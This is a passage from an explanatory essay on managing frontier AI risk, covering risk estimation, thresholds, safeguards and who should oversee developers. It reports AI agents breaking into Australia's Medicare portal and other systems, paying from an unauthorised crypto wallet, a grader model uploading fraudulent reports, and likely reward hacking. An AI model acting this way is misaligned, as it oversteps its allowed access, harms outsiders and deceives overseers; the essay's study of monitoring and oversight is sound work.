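The fifth step uses test scores to estimate real-world risk. The researchers might ask experts to suppose that a certain task is the hardest a model can solve, then estimate the chance that a criminal group with full access to the model could develop a particular kind of malware. They repeat the question for about five increasingly difficult tasks to get a rough curve relating test performance to that chance. For each answer, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss and revise their answers.

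The simulation repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges and calculates the damage. The resulting distribution shows the chance that annual damage will exceed a given sum. Murray and colleagues published their figures for cyberattacks in a companion paper.

They also tested one of their expert reviewers by secretly falsifying three of 12 probabilities and the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but the test involved only one person, and an expert who can spot a planted error may still make mistakes that are common in the profession.

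Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) instead adapted probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*. As Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, assessors go systematically through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, the actions open to it and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths forward from the system's features to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that could cause them. This covers more possibilities than starting with a few well-known attacks, though Murray and colleagues think it may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

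Wisakanto's formula is a shorter version of the chain above. It multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that somebody misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. Assessors place the likelihood in one of a set of broad bands spanning orders of magnitude and combine it with the severity on a ten-level scale. They also record their assumptions and uncertainties.

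Broad ranges are appropriate because each step in the chain adds uncertainty. In the example with 200 criminal groups, suppose that the share of groups that try, the share of targets that are exposed and the damage per attack are each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, the expected damage could be from about $0.8 million to $36 million a year for the model on the developer's servers, and from about $16 million to $724 million a year for the published weights.

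### Are the numbers just guesswork?

Many of the numbers are guesses, and critics have good reasons to distrust them. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and report no consensus on what counts as state-of-the-art AI risk modelling, although the EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to use it. Classical probabilistic assessment works best when engineers can list the ways a system might fail, but general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

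Researchers also have little data for checking the estimates, because they can link few recorded harms directly to AI. Even specialists misjudge how quickly abilities will improve. Constantin reported that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold out much longer. Breaking a scenario into smaller steps doesn't always help, because the experts may each imagine a different attack and a detailed model will leave out some routes, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge.

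The defenders reply, as Campos did about the word "unlikely", that verbal assessments contain the same guesses but make them harder to check. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, reviewers know that something in the model was wrong. With numbers, reviewers can also see when two analysts agree on an AI model's ability and differ only over how many criminals will try to use it.

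As in the chatbot example, a rough range can settle a decision if all of it falls on one side of the limit. If a regulator limited expected damage to $100 million a year, the developer could keep the model on its own servers without further research, but it would need better evidence before publishing the weights.

This is a good defence of using estimates to compare options and find the links that matter most. It is a much weaker reason to treat a low estimate as proof of safety, particularly for a catastrophe that has never happened. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine probabilities with firm requirements for unacceptable events. They think AI needs both too, but say developers can't yet give strong guarantees because they don't understand well enough how their models work internally.

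The methods also need testing by people who didn't invent them. SaferAI, where Campos works, produced most of the research by Touzet, Murray and their colleagues. Both Murray and Wisakanto helped write the 2026 review. A useful check would be to have two unconnected teams estimate the same risk and compare their answers.

### Limits on ability and limits on harm

A risk threshold limits how much harm people will accept, unlike a capability threshold. For example, Campos and colleagues suggest allowing at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. AISI said the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the company's "Critical" capability threshold, but this doesn't determine what probability of a damaging attack would be acceptable.

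Capability thresholds are practical because a developer can test a model before release, without forecasting how many criminals will use it, and can prepare safeguards before anyone is harmed. But a threshold based only on ability would treat the two versions of the model in the invented example alike, despite the twentyfold difference in risk. It can also miss dangerous combinations of abilities. Murray and colleagues point out that one ability may cause little concern until a model has another to go with it.

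Campos and colleagues propose deriving the capability threshold from a limit on harm, which would avoid the first problem. A developer that planned to publish a model's weights would then have a lower capability threshold than one that kept them private.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more general kind of limit on ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). AI companies would agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of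 10, and one that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5.

A developer can calculate perplexity automatically while a model is still in training, but it is linked even less directly to harm than a hacking score is. To estimate risk from it, somebody would have to show which dangerous abilities tend to appear at each level of perplexity, and then work out how those abilities could lead to harm.

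Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Developers could use it to make a model much better at breaking into networks without making it much better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity would not stop them.

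Kaplan's post also contains evidence that such measures can become outdated. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That threshold determines which developers California's SB 53 covers, and a rule that applied only to individual models above it would miss some of the most capable ones.

OpenAI's proposal connects its measure to action, because a company would need adequate safeguards to continue. But whether safeguards are adequate depends on how much harm people are willing to risk, so the companies would still have to agree on a limit, which can't be derived from perplexity.

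## What has to happen after an assessment?

After an assessment, somebody has to choose a treatment, check that it works, accept or refuse the risk that remains, monitor the system, and reassess when something important changes.

### Choosing a treatment: Kimi K3.1 Pro

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, covers five practices that developers use: filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data, training the model further to make it safer, monitoring its use, restricting access to it, and testing it before deployment. Testing reduces risk only if somebody acts on the results.

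How a developer releases a model limits how it can treat the risks. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban accounts or withdraw the model, but one that publishes the weights has to rely on changes it made to the model beforehand.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps in October 2026, with the weights due by 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training so that the model wouldn't extend what freely available models could do. Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

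| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, but it still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one model to the next, so they prevented only about a sixth of that rise. The most likely explanation is that hacking and ordinary programming require many of the same skills. A model that gets better at understanding code also gets better at finding flaws in it, even if nobody trains it on attacks.

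These scores measure ability, so they don't give the residual risk, but they show that a treatment can work while the risk goes up. The released model is probably safer than the untreated version would have been, and probably more dangerous than K3. If Moonshot had reported only the drop from 90.5% to 81%, it would have described the treatment accurately but left out the larger change.

Moonshot's aim of not extending what free models can do works as a kind of risk criterion. The company met it on this test, since the released version did not beat DeepSeek's model, though the untreated version would have. But this limit rises whenever anyone publishes a more capable model. If every developer used it, each release could pass while the hacking ability available to criminals kept growing.

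### Checking that the treatment works

A safeguard that works in the developer's own tests may fail once somebody tries to undo it. If a model's weights are published, an attacker can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small amount of new data. In October 2026, AISI reported that data filtering for open-weight protein models, which biologists use to study and design proteins, was effective and selective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

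This suggests a way to test how long Moonshot's cuts would last, though it can't tell us the answer, because protein models are very different from Kimi. Testers could take the weights, some material about cyberattacks and a realistic budget, and see how far they could push the score back towards 90.5%. If they could restore it for a few thousand dollars, the treatment would offer little protection against a determined criminal. Moonshot would need the answer before publishing the weights, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that open models' growing cyber abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

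Safeguards outside the model also need checking. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA set out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. They advise organisations to test safeguards with both people and AI before relying on them, and to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. They also advise checking the monitors, since a monitor that reports no problems may be broken.

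The medical chatbot company could check its nurses by slipping 50 invented emergencies into the conversations they review. Suppose they catch 40. That matches the 80% the company assumed, but with only 50 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Without the nurses, the chatbot's mistakes would cause three serious harms a month, even after the company narrowed its uses. If the nurses catch 67% of those mistakes, about one harm a month remains, which is right at the limit. The company would have some evidence that the risk treatment was adequate, but no margin for error in its other estimates.

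### Accepting or refusing the remaining risk

Once the company knows what risk remains, somebody has to decide whether to go ahead. The US Department of Defense treats each acceptance as valid only for a particular configuration, use and environment, and AI companies could sensibly do the same. A record of the chatbot decision might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Keep the service running with the nurses and the narrower uses |
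| Risk owner | The medical director, who can suspend the service |
| Criterion | At most one serious harm a month on average, with the date the company set it |
| Estimate | 0.6 a month, with a range of 0.3 to 1.2 |
| Reasons | Why the company is going ahead although the range includes the limit, and how it will improve the estimate |
| Lapses | After six months, or sooner if urgent cases exceed 3% of conversations, the nurses catch fewer than 70% of misses, or the company changes the model |

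The risk owner should be a named person with the power to stop the service. If the record lists only a committee, each member may assume that someone else is monitoring the risk.

The conditions for lapsing should take effect before the risk exceeds the limit. The expected harm would be 0.9 a month if urgent cases rose from 2% to 3% of conversations, or if the nurses' catch rate fell from 80% to 70%. Either change alone would still leave the company a little time to act. But if both happened together, the expected harm would be 1.35 a month, although neither measure had passed its own trigger. The company should therefore recalculate the total regularly as well as watching each measure.

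If the owner refuses to accept the risk, the record should list what would have to change before the company tries again. AISI did this after an incident in one of its own cyber tests. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in the test had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It had given the agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during the tests, and a review of test design. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the changes and could resume most testing. Because AISI had published the conditions first, outsiders could compare them with what it did.

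### What should trigger a new assessment

A decision to accept a risk depends on assumptions about the system, its safeguards and the people who use it. When one of these changes, the company needs to check whether the old estimate still holds.

| Trigger | Why the old estimate may be wrong |
|---|---|
| A more capable version | The model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did |
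| New tools or permissions | A chatbot that can change prescriptions may cause harm directly, without a user acting on its advice |
| New users | Children may describe symptoms differently from adults, or be more likely to follow bad advice |
| A failed safeguard | The estimate assumed that the safeguard worked |
| An incident or near miss | It may reveal a route to harm that nobody had identified |
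| Internal use before release | Staff may give a model more access, with fewer safeguards, than customers will |

Some triggers require only a partial reassessment. If the chatbot company starts serving a new group of users, it can keep the list of hazards and recheck the estimates that depend on who the users are. But if an incident reveals an unfamiliar hazard, the company has to go back to identifying hazards.

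The company should also decide in advance what counts as an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine the limits its operator set. A near miss is an event that didn't go that far but posed a foreseeable risk of doing so. The definition deliberately excludes cases where an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, because the agent is then following the attacker's instructions. A company that used only this definition would need a separate trigger for hijacked agents.

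Companies may also have legal duties to report incidents, but they can report only the incidents they have noticed.

### How OpenAI found out about its agents

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model paid from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it.

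The breach of an Australian Medicare portal is the easiest to trace, because the government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or other personal information.

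| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that the agency running Medicare keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the security flaw | 88 |
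| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the incident | 92 |

Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that the prime minister complained about how long OpenAI took to reveal the breach. Most of the delay was at OpenAI, but the government then took another nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

Treatment failed first, because OpenAI's safeguards did not keep the agent out of someone else's system. Monitoring then failed to alert anyone in time to stop the agent. The later review worked, and it covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". But OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording the breach to tell the agency.

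OpenAI also treated the risk again afterwards. It says it has strengthened its security, blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, improved its grading of their behaviour, and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing. The extended monitoring suggests that some of this activity was previously unmonitored, which would help explain why the company took so long to notice, but this is an inference. Any claim about OpenAI's earlier risk assessment is also an inference, because the events are consistent with the company either overlooking the danger of giving the agent internet access or identifying the danger and accepting it.

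The cause of the behaviour is also less certain. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, argued that OpenAI's automated graders had probably rewarded successful cheating in earlier training. He was writing about a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hospital case is consistent with his explanation, because the automated grader marked some of the model's answers correct and did not consistently flag its behaviour.

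Accounts of two other incidents rely partly on unnamed sources. People familiar with the Hugging Face investigation said OpenAI didn't notice the attack until well after others had contained it, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed its agents had hijacked a German wiki only after Reuters broke the story, though some employees said they had known for weeks. If both accounts are right, better monitoring would have helped in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI was late to detect the attack, but not in the German case, where the company knew about the hijacking and didn't disclose it.

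In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a policy for tracking, investigating and reporting such behaviour. The company disclosed a case from 6 October within ten days, which is much faster, though one case doesn't establish a trend. In that case, a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in a test. A company that uses AI to monitor AI therefore has to monitor the monitoring model too.

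### Risks that arise before release

On 12 October 2026 AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, its view of the technical practices that developers most urgently need. AISI said AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

This undermines the idea of a single assessment before release. Unlike the medical chatbot, an agent with internet access can harm outsiders while it is still on its developer's server. OpenAI's agent had no customers when it broke into Australia's Medicare portal, so even a perfect assessment just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

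Testing can also create risk. In AISI's own incident, its agents acted against real people during a model evaluation meant to provide evidence about danger. Somebody therefore has to assess the risk of a test before running it, especially when the test gives a model real tools.

A developer could instead make a decision at each point where the model gains new abilities or access: before continuing a training run, before connecting the model to the internet, before letting staff use it, and before release. OpenAI moved towards this in September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence of the kind that aviation and nuclear companies prepare. OpenAI describes that as an aspiration, because each new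 level of ability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict.

By November OpenAI was also describing different safeguards for different stages in *Managing frontier AI risk*: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. Release still needs its own assessment because it gives access to customers and attackers who had none before.

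These practices are largely voluntary. AISI said it was not trying to impose requirements on developers, but hoped shared practices could later inform formal standards. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists insufficient controls on training, containment and internal use among ten critical gaps in the UK's approach.

### Does continuous management turn into paperwork?

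Continuous risk management costs money and slows people down. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about a fifth of computing power. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) acknowledges that frequent audits keep findings current but add friction for development and safety teams. Critics also fear that staff will learn to complete the forms without thinking about the danger.

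In 2006, for example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The contractor and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe and treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

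Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", so that people would look for dangers instead of trying to prove that the aircraft was safe. He also wanted them to be shorter, easier to understand and proportionate to the risk. The Nimrod disaster is therefore strong evidence against long documents that nobody questions, but it only weakly supports the view that people should stop managing a risk after assessing it.

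Financial regulation suggests that a more selective process can also cost less. US law has required listed companies to assess their financial controls every year since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. In 2007, regulators told companies and auditors to concentrate on the largest risks. A 2009 study by the Securities and Exchange Commission found that the average annual cost for companies with audited controls fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million after this change. That is still expensive, and checking a company's accounts is easier than predicting what an AI agent will do.

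AI companies can limit the work by matching it to the danger and repeating it only when specific triggers occur. The chatbot company needs a one-page record, a few monthly measurements and a medical director who will act on them. A developer whose agents can break into government systems needs far more, including people who can stop a run in progress, and it may be reasonable for that developer to devote a fifth of its computing power to the work.

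## Who should assess, who should decide and who should check?

Developers should assess and treat the risks of their own AI systems, because they know the most about them. But other people should check that work, and when a danger falls mainly on people other than the developers, an elected government should set the limit. At present developers do most of this themselves, and outside reviewers usually can't make them change anything.

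### Four roles

The medical chatbot company needs people in four roles:

- The product team builds and runs the chatbot. It creates the risk and has to manage it from day to day.
- Analysts assess the risk. They produce the estimate of 0.6 serious harms a month and compare it with the limit of one.
- The medical director, the named risk owner, accepts the remaining risk or suspends the service.
- An auditor checks whether everyone else is doing their job.

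A small company may have to give one person two of these roles, and some combinations are worse than others. A product team that estimates its own risk a week before launch has a reason to find a low figure. An auditor who works for the medical director may hesitate to report that the director ignored three months of bad results. The roles can be in the same organisation, because separating them that way matters less than who can overrule or dismiss whom. The Red Book committee declined to recommend separate organisations for US regulators.

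### The three lines model

Many large companies divide these roles using the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors published in 2013 and revised in 2020. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how an AI developer could apply it.

The first line consists of the teams that build products and manage the resulting risks. In a research lab these would be the research leads, with an executive such as the chief technology officer ultimately responsible. The second line gives them specialist help but also monitors and challenges them. It would include the risk management team, led by a chief risk officer, and usually the lawyers. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and reports to the board of directors, so that managers can't suppress its findings.

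The three lines don't correspond exactly to the four roles. The board, which oversees the managers and can replace the chief executive, isn't one of the lines. Schuett also gives the first line much of the assessment, including estimating how likely and severe the harms are. A company could therefore have all three lines and still let researchers estimate the risk of their own model, with only the second line to question their estimate.

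Board members from outside the company work part-time and depend heavily on what its executives tell them. Internal auditors give the board another source of information. Schuett doesn't think external auditors can replace internal ones, because external auditors may lack context, the company may not trust them with sensitive research, and their audits usually cover only a single point in time.

The model became popular in finance after the crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal audit professionals, 75% said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Its critics say banks rewarded the first line for profits, while the second line was too close to the risk-takers and often lacked the skills to challenge them. The second line may also not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

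In 2022, neither the big technology companies nor the smaller AI labs appeared to have adopted the model, although the big companies did have internal auditors. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice now promise to assign similar responsibilities. With so little evidence, the model is best used to find roles that nobody fills, and it can't show whether people perform their roles well.

### Testing a model, reviewing an estimate, auditing a process

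Outsiders can examine a model, an estimate of its risk, or a company's process for managing that risk.

| Object | What outsiders could do with the chatbot | What they could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model (testing) | Give it 300 urgent cases | It misses too many heart attacks | The nurses are overworked, or urgent cases have doubled |
| The risk estimate (review) | Check the data and reasoning behind "0.6 serious harms a month" | Weak evidence, mistakes, and routes to harm that the analysts left out | The company withheld data, or nobody acts on the figure |
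| The management process (audit) | Read the records, interview staff and trace how the company handled one incident | The company raised its limit after seeing the results, or nobody reads the alerts | A hazard that nobody has looked for |

People use the word "audit" for all three. Schuett's examples include a "model audit", which assesses the model and its training data, and a "governance audit", which assesses the company. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) likewise distinguishes audits of AI systems and services from audits of an organisation's internal controls. When a developer says it has passed an audit, a reader needs to know what the auditors examined.

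OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal shows why it matters whether a check examines the agent or the company's process. Testing the agent might have shown that it could and would break into such a system. But an audit of the company's process would be needed to explain why OpenAI recorded the breach and then waited weeks to report it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR but was giving her own views in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), thinks much of the talk about auditing and verification is premature. She argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have outsiders investigate the main questions themselves and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists could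 reach their own conclusions and judge whether the investigators were incompetent or too friendly to the company.

Her objection applies mostly to reviews of risk estimates. An auditor doesn't need a mature science to find out whether a company investigated an incident or kept a promise to delay a release. But a company could pass that kind of audit while seriously underestimating the chance of a catastrophe.

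### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that proposed responsible scaling policies in 2023, has examined Anthropic several times. Its most important work, published on 5 November 2026, looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this danger. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

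In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

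In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold by then.

Anthropic's public wording was defensible, because its private estimate of 1.97 was below the threshold of two. But the uncertainty was much larger than 0.03, so nobody could be confident which side of the threshold the company was on, and readers of the public version couldn't tell how close it was. METR found this problem, which testing a model would not have revealed, by comparing what the company published with its private estimate.

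METR also made its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but it gave the group free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

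Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's employees had said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. An employee who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the computers to run it.

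Even with METR's estimate, somebody still had to judge whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The threshold concerns overall progress, whereas METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and their starting periods are defined differently.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's publications. METR said in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to tell readers where a redaction mattered to its conclusions.

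Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers speed up. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The reason is plausible, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help competitors. But it also means that the evidence is hardest to publish when the danger is greatest. Public officials could read the evidence in confidence, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a call for the US Congress to subpoena it.

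METR's earlier work shows how much a review depends on the terms of access. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One weakness was a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its size and framing. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

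In September, METR (2026) also evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it redacted nothing.

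The terms for outside evaluators have since improved. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that six people from METR would get nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

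### What METR could not decide

In November, METR examined one risk estimate and produced part of another. It did not test Anthropic's unreleased models, and it neither requested nor received permission to use them. It also did not set out to audit whether the company's approvals, monitoring and incident procedures worked.

METR also had no authority to require Anthropic to hand over a document, publish the redacted evidence, declare that it had crossed the threshold, or slow down. Anthropic wrote the threshold and, according to the contents page of its August report, had updated it since the previous report. Anthropic also estimated its own position relative to the threshold and decided when to announce that it had reached it.

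Anthropic made that announcement on 10 November, in an amended filing for investors. It said it based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR's findings may have contributed, but Anthropic had told investors in an earlier filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Publishing a disagreement puts pressure on a company, because employees, investors and legislators can ask about it. But that pressure depends on the company giving the reviewers access, and on somebody with more power reading what they publish.

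### Who should set the limit

A developer that sets its own limit decides how much risk other people bear, usually without asking them. It also can't control the total risk from all developers. Suppose ten developers each accept a 1% chance per year that criminals will use their model to cause $500 million in damage. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model leads to such damage is about 9.6% a year. Keeping the total to 1% would mean limiting each developer to about 0.1%, much as aviation regulators divided their allowance among 100 failure conditions. No developer can do this alone, because it would have to know and limit how much risk the others accept.

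The British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November 2026 that the government must ultimately decide which risks society should accept, answering to Parliament and drawing on advice from researchers and companies. Several of the gaps the committee identified correspond to the roles above. The UK has no definition of acceptable harm, no legal power for assessors to access models, no independent verification of developers' safety claims, and no power to halt a deployment.

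The UK has expert testers at the AI Security Institute. But the committee points out that the institute isn't a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or action when the public and company assessments differ. METR and Anthropic disagreed in this way over the August report, and nobody had the authority to settle the disagreement.

Asking the public directly would work for some parts of the decision. Voters can say whether a certain chance of a disaster is worth the benefits of better medicine or cheaper software, though they can't be expected to choose a failure rate for a safeguard. Parliament could turn their answer into a limit on harm, regulators could work out what that limit requires of each developer, and developers could choose how to meet it. Governments have their own interests in economic growth and military power, so they too should publish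 their limits and reasons.

The United States shows what can happen without that. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), Lawfare described the result as licensing in practice.

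The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The US government has the power the British committee wants, to stop a model's release, but outsiders can't tell how dangerous a model must be before officials use that power. Developers therefore can't plan their safeguards around the limit, and voters can't judge whether it is right.

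Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, proposes a legal framework for testing models before release. Developers would evaluate their own models, qualified third parties would assess them, and the most advanced models would also have to undergo government testing. Microsoft wants legislators to authorize governments in advance to respond in stages, first by requiring more information or stronger safeguards and eventually by restricting a developer's access to computing power. The company also calls for limits on AI that does AI research by itself.

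Microsoft's support for a legal duty is notable because the company sells AI, although it also wants governments to build on the standards that industry is already developing. That would save time, but a regulator that adopted the industry's tests might also adopt their gaps, such as the lack of a search for unfamiliar risks. A test just before release would not have prevented the Medicare breach either. Someone still has to decide which test results are bad enough to stop a release, and Microsoft would leave the most important decisions to governments.

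### The case for leaving more to developers

Developers have knowledge that outsiders can't easily acquire. METR spent about half a person-year on one question at one company, with help from the company's staff, and still couldn't rule out anything between 1.3 and 3. If a regulator wanted equally detailed answers to four questions at each of ten companies every six months, it would need about 42 full-time specialists. Hiring that many is possible, but AI companies compete for the same people, and the British committee says AI safety can't be managed unless the government assembles the right skills.

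Early rules may also require the wrong thing. If scientists don't yet know how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, a legal limit could force companies to optimise for a poor test. California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds partly for this reason. Companies can also act faster than legislators. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety, and she wants them to keep slowing down when necessary.

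National limits are also weak because, as the British committee acknowledges, companies in the United States and China develop most of the strongest models. A strict British limit would not stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights, which people in Britain could then download. The committee therefore wants international cooperation and a convention on AI safety as well as domestic law.

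These are good reasons to let developers design their own tests and safeguards, and to expect them to stop a dangerous training run without waiting for an official, but much weaker reasons to let them choose how much harm other people should risk. An engineer may know better than anyone how often a safeguard fails, but can't infer from that whether a 1% yearly chance of disaster is acceptable to the people who would suffer it. Where the science is too uncertain for a numerical limit, a government can still require developers to publish their own limits before testing, let inspectors see the evidence in confidence, and explain any later change to those limits.
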